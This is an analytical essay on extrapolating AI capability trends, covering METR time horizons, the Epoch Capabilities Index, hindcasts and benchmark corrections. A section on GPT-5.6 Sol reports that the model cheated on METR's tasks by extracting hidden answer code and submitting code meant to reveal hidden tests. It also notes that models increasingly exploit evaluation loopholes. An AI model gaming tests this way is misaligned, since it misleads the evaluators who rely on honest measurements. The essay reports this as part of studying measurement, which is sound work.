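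But some of the correlation may come from how the prices were recorded. Many of Farmer and Lafond's figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk creates a correlation of up to 0.25 between successive changes, even when the underlying shocks are independent. Their direct estimates from individual price series imply a correlation of about 0.24, which averaging alone could produce.

Even so, the next step in AI need not be as unpredictable as next month's share index. Employees at an AI company may know a model's test scores weeks before its release, and outsiders can sometimes see a new data centre under construction. Share prices also make extreme moves more often than a normal distribution would produce, whereas Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of this in their technology forecasts. That is mildly reassuring, but their records were short, so they could easily have missed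 rare breaks.

### Ceilings, records and public targets

A share index has no maximum, but a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. If a frontier score is 70% and has been rising by 15 points a year, a random walk with the same drift gives a central forecast of 115% after three years. Fluctuations in the score must also shrink as it nears 100%, because a system that scores 98% can gain at most two more points. The financial equation works better for measures without an upper limit, such as cost or the length of task a system can complete.

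A frontier score never falls on an unchanged test, so it resembles the all-time high of a share index rather than the index itself. Suppose a frontier score stays flat for 11 months and then jumps 12 points when a company releases a new model. Its average gain is one point a month, with a monthly volatility of about 3.5 points. A normal random walk with that average and volatility would have a 39% chance of falling in any month, but the real chance is zero. The useful short-term questions are how long the score will stay flat and how large the next jump will be. The lack of past falls is no evidence of how reliable the underlying trend is.

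Public forecasts can also affect technology and share prices differently. If investors believe a prediction that shares will be 20% higher in a year, they bid up prices now and leave less of the gain for later. Moore's law gave the chip industry a shared target. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had a reason to spend whatever it took to keep up, and equipment makers could prepare for the same dates.

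When companies treat a trend as a target, they can make it steadier than the technical difficulties would suggest. This also makes the trend harder to extrapolate, because the target affects the outcome only while companies can afford to pursue it, and costs may be rising rapidly even when progress looks smooth. If AI companies plan their spending around a published trend, the trend's past accuracy is partly evidence of their willingness to spend.

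### Why faster progress is less steady

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. A straight line through their data accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. This link may reflect a trade-off like the one in finance, where investors generally expect higher average returns from riskier assets, or faster improvement may simply amplify fluctuations.

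In finance, the trade-off between risk and return comes from prices. When investors dislike an asset's risk, they pay less for it, which raises the return a new buyer can expect. Technology has no obvious equivalent, since an engineer can't make a method improve faster just by accepting a more uncertain result.

Amplification can arise without such a mechanism if technologies improve through separate jumps. Volatility then grows with the square root of the improvement rate if faster-improving technologies have more frequent jumps of the same size, and in proportion to the rate if they have larger jumps at the same frequency. Farmer and Lafond's fitted curve is between the two, with volatility rising as the 0.72 power of the improvement rate.

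The link between speed of improvement and volatility is less certain than 87% suggests. Five of the 53 technologies have a large influence on the straight line: transistors, two kinds of computer storage or memory, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. They are the only ones that improved by more than about 12% a year in logarithms. The sample also leaves out corn and Brazilian ethanol, which makes the link look stronger because both were volatile but improved slowly if at all.

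Portfolio theory, the mathematics of dividing money among risky investments, also needs changing for technologies. *Wright Meets Markowitz*, a 2019 paper by Way, Lafond and colleagues cited in Lafond's review, examines this problem. Buying a company's shares doesn't by itself make the company more productive, but investing in a technology pays for more production, which makes the technology cheaper under Wright's law. An investor therefore has a reason to concentrate money on one technology, as well as the usual reason to spread it among several in case one fails.

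### Testing whether revisions are predictable

The comparison with markets also suggests a way to check forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability tomorrow should raise it today, so their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Revisions can be large, but nobody should be able to predict their average direction from information the forecaster already had.

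*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a simple test, which is to check whether changes in a forecast are correlated from one day to the next. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) propose another in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If the forecaster is rational, the average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

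Their example is a forecast that two fair coins will both land heads. It starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast falls to 0% and the total movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second coin, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case has a 50% chance, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the coins remove.

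Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, a sign that the forecasters overreacted or gave too little weight to earlier information. On Betfair, a large betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction for sports events were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. This would be expected if traders remove predictable changes, but sports results arrive much faster and more clearly than results about AI.

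Repeated revisions in one direction can suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, but they don't prove it. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening this year, and the risk is the same each month until it does. If nothing happens, a rational forecast falls to 28% after one month, 16% after six and 3% after 11. The forecaster therefore has a 70% chance of making only downward revisions all year. On average, these are balanced by the 30% chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%.

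Forecast dates are even harder to judge. Wiblin reports that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, but a single delay can't show that the forecasters were irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of revisions to an expected value could be very likely under some process, if the possible outcomes are unbounded. Metaculus also reports a median date, and medians don't have to follow the martingale rule. If a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year, its median date is always about six and a half years away, so a rational forecaster would make that date a year later every year until the milestone arrived.

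Evidence of bias would be stronger if forecasts on many independent questions kept moving in a direction that people could have predicted.

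## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

AI capability has no constant unit like a watt of solar capacity, and most benchmarks saturate too soon to provide a long data series. Two organisations have built measures that last longer. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both measures have risen steadily enough for people to extrapolate them, but their growth sped up in 2024, so forecasters have to decide how much of the earlier record still applies.

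### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and pays skilled people to do them. The time they need becomes the length of the task. METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks and records where it succeeds. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this relationship:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

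Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86. The curve gives it a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour one. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR also calculates an 80% horizon from the same curve. For this hypothetical model, it would be 12 minutes.

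A 60-minute horizon refers to tasks that would take a person an hour, not to how long the model works. The model may finish such a task in a few minutes, or fail.

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that set a record when they came out, then fits a straight line. If the logarithm is base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and its reciprocal is the doubling time in years.

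The method needs tasks that are hard enough for the best models to fail. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates, with a larger set of tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert. Within months, this set was no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic previewed in spring 2026, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

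### The fitting window decides the forecast

METR's January table gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. Forecasters often ask when a model will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is almost exactly five doublings from 320 minutes. How long five doublings take depends on which past models the forecaster uses to fit the line:

| Models used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
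|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

All three forecasts start from the same model on the same date, so the 17-month gap comes entirely from the slope. Including older data improves the forecast if the slope is constant, as Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes, but makes it worse if the slope has changed. A short window reflects the change sooner, but it includes very few models. METR's first report of a faster recent trend, in 2025, was based on only six data points, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*.

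A METR staff member made a similar comparison in 2025 in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. With a doubling time of four months, as METR had measured since 2024, models would reach a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours) by the end of 2027. With the long-run doubling time of seven months, they would reach it by the end of 2029. The author expected the faster trend to fit better, but advised against extending either much past one work-month, because AI might then be doing a large part of AI research and changing the pace of progress.

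The required success rate affects the forecast less than the window does. In the same post, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delayed the fast forecast by a few months and the slow one by about a year. If the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, the stricter standard adds a fixed number of doublings, which take longer on the slower trend. But readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons had begun to diverge in recent models after years of moving together, so a forecaster who cares about reliable work can't simply apply a fixed delay to the headline trend.

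### A rough hindcast of 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. METR estimates the older model's time horizon at 60 minutes. If time horizons doubled every 207 days, close to the seven months that METR reported in 2025, the newer model's would be about 190 minutes. If they doubled every 89 days, it would be about 890 minutes. METR measured 719 minutes, so the first forecast was too low by a factor of almost four and the second was too high by about a quarter.

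This comparison makes the fast rate look more accurate than it should, because METR calculated that rate in January 2026 using models that came out during the forecast period. The fastest rate available to a forecaster in early 2025 was the four-month doubling time, which gives about 430 minutes. That trend would have reached 719 minutes three months late, and the seven-month trend would have reached it 13 months late, in March 2027.

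METR also corrected its data during the period, in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, or 870 minutes, and a forecast using the 89-day rate would have matched that almost exactly. The 60-minute starting value predates the correction and the 719-minute value follows it, so the hindcast can't separate forecast accuracy from the change in measurement.

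The choice of end point matters even more. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon at about six and a half hours. If Anthropic had released its model a month later, the four-month trend would have been slightly too high in early February instead of 40% too low. The hindcast is reasonable evidence against the seven-month rate for this period, but it can't distinguish between doubling times of three and four months.

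### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Few benchmarks can usefully compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026, because the easy tests are saturated and the hard ones are too hard for GPT-4. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their method, which Epoch uses for the ECI, assumes that

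score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. The harder benchmark is then two units more difficult. If model B is tested only on the harder one and scores 73%, B is two units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easier one. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

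The ECI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise over time isn't built into the method. But the size of a point depends on the logistic formula, and a ten-point gain may not be equally useful everywhere on the scale.

ECI scores and time horizons are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures. When tested on the rest, the line explained 85% of the variation. They measured progress of 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, which by their formula multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months. The agreement is reassuring, but both measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, so a forecaster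 shouldn't count them as two independent confirmations.

### The index one, four and eight quarters ahead

At the end of each quarter from December 2024 to September 2026, the highest ECI score so far was 142.7, 144.9, 148.0, 150.0, 154.7, 157.9, 162.5 and 167. The seven steps between these values average 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the index is a random walk with drift, these numbers go straight into the earlier error formula, K²(τ + τ²/m), with seven steps as the data:

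| Quarters ahead | Expected ECI | Standard error | 90% range | Standard error in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170.5 | 1.2 | 168 to 173 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 180.9 | 2.9 | 175 to 186 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 194.8 | 4.7 | 186 to 204 | 4.1 |

The ranges account for the uncertainty from estimating volatility with only seven steps. The pattern resembles the one for solar panels. The error in points is almost four times as large eight quarters ahead as one quarter ahead, but as a share of the forecast horizon it falls from 35% to 17%.

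The index is very smooth, though, with a yearly drift about 6 times its volatility, compared with 0.67 times for solar modules. Part of this smoothness comes from combining many benchmarks and several competing companies, and from counting only records. The eight values also come from a single period, after AI companies had begun to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Volatility estimated within that period doesn't reflect how often such periods end.

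The eight records come from several editions of the index, and Epoch recalculates old scores as new results arrive. This makes little difference here. In the 1 September 2026 edition, which has records up to June, the average step is 3.3 and the standard deviation is still 1.1.

The starting date matters more. The series begins just after a quarter in which the record rose by six points, from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 for o1 in December. Without that quarter, progress appears to accelerate clearly, from an average of 2.4 points over the first three steps to 4.3 over the last four. If the quarter is included, the index gained 13.4 points in the year to September 2025 and 17 in the following year, a much smaller change of pace.

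Epoch AI fits a straight line to the records since September 2024, and it rises 14 points a year. In a short test, the line fitted to records up to June 2026 gave a forecast of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch scored it at 167. The forecast was 1.7 points too low, or about six weeks of progress, while a forecast of no change since June would have been 4.5 points too low. The range also included the no-change forecast, so the result would have fallen within it even if progress had stopped.

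Epoch's line gives 170.0 for 1 January 2027. A random walk starting from GPT-6 Astra gives about 171.6, because it treats Astra's lead over the line as permanent. The two forecasts are only 1.6 points apart, so one result can't settle which method better describes AI progress.

### A steady index with jumps on single benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September on the foundation's standard software. Over roughly the same period, the ECI record rose by only eight or nine points, close to its usual pace.

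Logistic curves explain much of this contrast. Epoch AI's index page converts ECI values into expected scores on individual benchmarks, and on some benchmarks a small gain in the index produces a large gain in the score. On a logistic curve through the first and last of the three ARC-AGI-3 results, a model goes from 10% to 90% with a gain of only nine ECI points, which takes about eight months at 14 points a year. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast the index would rise could still get next quarter's score badly wrong by misjudging where the steep part of the curve begins.

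The same curve gives 11% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30%. Models have different strengths, which a single index doesn't capture. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They take this as weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different skills.

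The position of the steep part is hardest to estimate when every model scores near zero, because all we can tell from such scores is that the test is hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Similarly, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some competence, but not for tasks it can barely do. As an example, he reproduces a 2016 table of important AI capabilities that omits answering questions, programming, mathematics and generating images, all of which seemed central by 2025.

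For such tasks, Erdil would reason from the human brain instead. He estimates that AI developers already have as much computing power and data as a brain uses in a lifetime, and lack only an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that the computing needed to find one could be anywhere between the total done so far, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45 operations, with each factor of ten equally likely. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of up to 20% of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. This estimate isn't anchored to what AI can do today, but it depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution, which no benchmark can check, whereas forecasts made by extrapolation can be shown to be wrong within a year.

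### Testing for the speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gave Epoch's first estimate of the change in pace, from about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 to about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller and later acceleration in METR's time horizon, of 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

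A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared hindcasts instead. Epoch ran repeated hindcasts with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, adding one observation at a time. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error within six months. It applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

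On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because companies hadn't focused their training on such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The acceleration may therefore be smaller for other kinds of work.

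Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch couldn't identify a precise growth rate. Curves that nearly match over six months can differ widely after five years. The test is good evidence against a single straight line since 2023, but it gives only weak evidence about which curve should replace it.

The winning model also depends on a distinction that forecasters couldn't have drawn before reasoning models existed. Ho and colleagues tested how a forecast made at the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, would have performed. They chose that date because it was close to a worst case. A straight line fitted to their capability scores up to that date would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year.

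Extrapolating from a shorter period produces a much larger error. In Epoch's September 2026 table, the record score rose by only 3.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. Extending that rate to August 2025 gives a score of 133, but GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, so progress looks slow when measured from its release. Measuring from just before a jump would make progress look fast.

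### What could slow the trend

AI companies have increased the computing power they use for training every year, and much of the measured progress depends on that growth. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models and found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about six a year. They estimated that if training computing stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 when computing grows too. That is about 7 points a year on the ECI scale instead of 13 or 14. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, and it may be too optimistic because researchers also need computing power to discover better algorithms.

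A slowdown could come well before companies run out of chips or electricity. *METR Time Horizons* predicts one in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its training computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without building new data centres. Once the share reaches half, the amount can at most double before further growth also requires new data centres. The post attributes part of the growth in METR's measure since 2024, which it estimates at about tenfold a year, to this one-time shift.

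The 2026 ECI records show no such slowdown so far. The prediction still has more than a year to run, and METR's time horizons can't test it while the best models exceed the range of METR's tasks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the more basic limits on computing growth that Epoch identified earlier at around 2030.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also steepen if AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. METR studied this possibility at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to unpublished test results, computing data and staff. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year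 "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025", according to the report as quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that assistance.

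Estimates of how much the pace has changed again depend on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks put the new pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The public ECI record shows a similar change, rising about 1.3 times as fast in the year to September 2026 as in the year before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, comparing later growth with that period would overstate the acceleration.

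Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, a fairly small difference given how much the argument depends on them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with AI, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

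In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

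Possible breaks in the trend are large compared with the error bars in the ECI table. Starting from 167 in September 2026, the existing trend leads to a record of about 181 a year later, with a 90% range of 175 to 186. The record would reach about 195 if the pace of the whole frontier doubled, or about 174 if the computing power used for training stopped growing. Both results fall outside the range because the random-walk formula assumes that the drift never changes. A forecaster who thinks either break has a real chance of happening within the year should therefore use a wider range.

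Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They give no probabilities in their summary. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can quickly detect a break in the trend, rather than extrapolation alone. They suggest reassessing longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

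Ho and colleagues tested how quickly benchmark data alone could reveal a break in the trend. In simulations with realistic noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. If a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that the pace had just doubled, and the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40%. On the historical data, the method found a break in April 2024 with an acceleration of 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set.

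## How benchmark limits and revisions distort forecasts

A trend in benchmark scores can change even when the AI systems have not. When METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12. A forecast of 14 hours would have gone from slightly too low to about a sixth too high.

### How a correction spreads into a forecast

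In its review of the method, METR (2026) explains that the mistake was a penalty on steep curves in the formula that relates success to task length. The strongest models fail so few tasks that their 50% point, the task length at which they succeed half the time, lies near the end of the data. The penalty flattened their curves, which moved that point to longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

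The correction therefore lowered the slope of the trend as well as its latest value. A forecaster could draw a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and extend it by the same interval. The forecast for January 2027 would be 210 hours with the original estimate for Opus 4.6 and 144 hours with the corrected one. If the older model's value stays the same, a 17% correction lowers the forecast by 32%.

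Other reasonable choices matter more than this mistake did. METR's standard curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. This happened because removing a few odd failures on short tasks made the curve steeper. The horizon also falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Almost all of that difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

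The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because these estimates are noisy, the longest are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR has little confidence in that adjustment.

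METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any of these modelling decisions. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

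In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that METR's tasks are too easy only if 50% success is enough, and that models have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. He is right that a higher standard delays saturation, but the measured horizons still depend on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

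### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Here cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) scored these attempts:

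| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A forecaster who started from Opus 4.6 in February and assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted about 27 hours for late June. That forecast is more than twice the first estimate, well under half of the second, and a tenth of the third. It lies inside both intervals METR gives, so the test can't show whether the forecast was right.

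METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It based its judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't use the judgement to test whether the trend continued. The problem is likely to recur, since Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

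### Different test software and corrected problems

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September, reports two scores for the model on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context over a long session.

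Suppose forecasters had been asked whether any system would score at least 90% by 5 September. A 20% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.04 if the question specified the standard software and 0.64 if it allowed OpenAI's features. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the higher one is better for estimating what Astra can do with software built for it. It would be a mistake to treat the whole difference between the 99.9% and the 30% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July as two months of progress.

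A benchmark's problems can also change. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, the hardest of which form Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The revised Tier 4, described in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43 problems, down from 50.

Even a small change to a benchmark's problems can affect a forecast. A model that solved 20 of the original 50 problems would score 40%. Dropping seven problems it failed would raise its score to 47%, and dropping seven it solved would lower it to 30%. Corrected answers could move the score further. The technology site QbitAI reports that the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% on the original problems in July 2025 to 97.6% on the revised ones in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Dropping seven problems can't explain a rise that large,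 but the exact rate of progress is unknown unless someone scores the older models on the revised problems.

### Straight lines through percentage scores

Even a test that never changes gives a misleading picture of the pace if people extrapolate its percentage scores in a straight line. Take a benchmark on which a model of capability x scores 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and suppose that x rises by exactly one unit every quarter. A forecaster who simply repeats the latest quarter's gain gets these results:

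| Capability now | Score now | Gain over the last quarter | Forecast for two quarters ahead | Actual score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3 points | 11% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 96% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 110% | 99% |

Capability grows at the same rate throughout, but progress looks slow near 0%, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. In the first row, the straight line puts a score of 50% almost four years away, but the model reaches it in nine months.

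The usual remedy is to extrapolate the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. This turns the curve back into a straight line but magnifies errors at the extremes. An increase from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds about as much as an increase from 50% to 67%, and on a 100-question test it could come from one lucky answer. Near the top of the scale, faulty questions distort forecasts. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores 90%, and a forecaster who assumes a maximum of 100% will mistake the test's limit for a slowdown in AI.

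Log-odds are also only one possible scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" require a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. He argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends partly on the scale. This is a serious objection to claims about the shape of progress in general, but it matters less for a forecast of a particular score, which can be right or wrong whatever the score means.

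When one test replaces another, the choice of scale can change how fast progress appears to be. Costa took six models with scores on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and estimated how much the new score rises for each unit of gain on the old one. The estimate was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score. If a forecaster joins the two series by adding a constant, gains on the two tests are therefore nearly equal in log-odds, but progress appears to speed up in percentage points. Six models are too few to settle which scale is right, and MMLU-Pro also tests somewhat different skills.

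### An audit of the public evidence

Costa made this comparison as part of an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of frontier AI. He had planned to forecast capability from training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, but found that the public data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so he examined the data instead. His record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 12 versions of benchmarks and 144 dated events, including model releases, test results and corrections.

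Of the 62 systems, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. This is because METR's measurements in the sample are all of closed models, whose parameters are private, and the companies that make them often don't disclose compute. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Anyone who uses these data to fit a line from compute to time horizon is therefore relying on seven models, all released before 2026.

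The audit also found a problem with combining results from different versions of METR's task set. Seven models had horizons on both the original version and version 1.1. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who uses old values for early models and new values for later ones could therefore mistake an effect of the change in test for faster progress. With seven models, Costa could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

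METR's version 1.1 programme supplied nearly three-quarters of the audit's 71 quantitative results, and only six of the 71 come from peer-reviewed publications. By a standard index of concentration, the evidence is about as diverse as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks favour a skill that AI companies happen to be training, many of the results will be wrong in the same direction.

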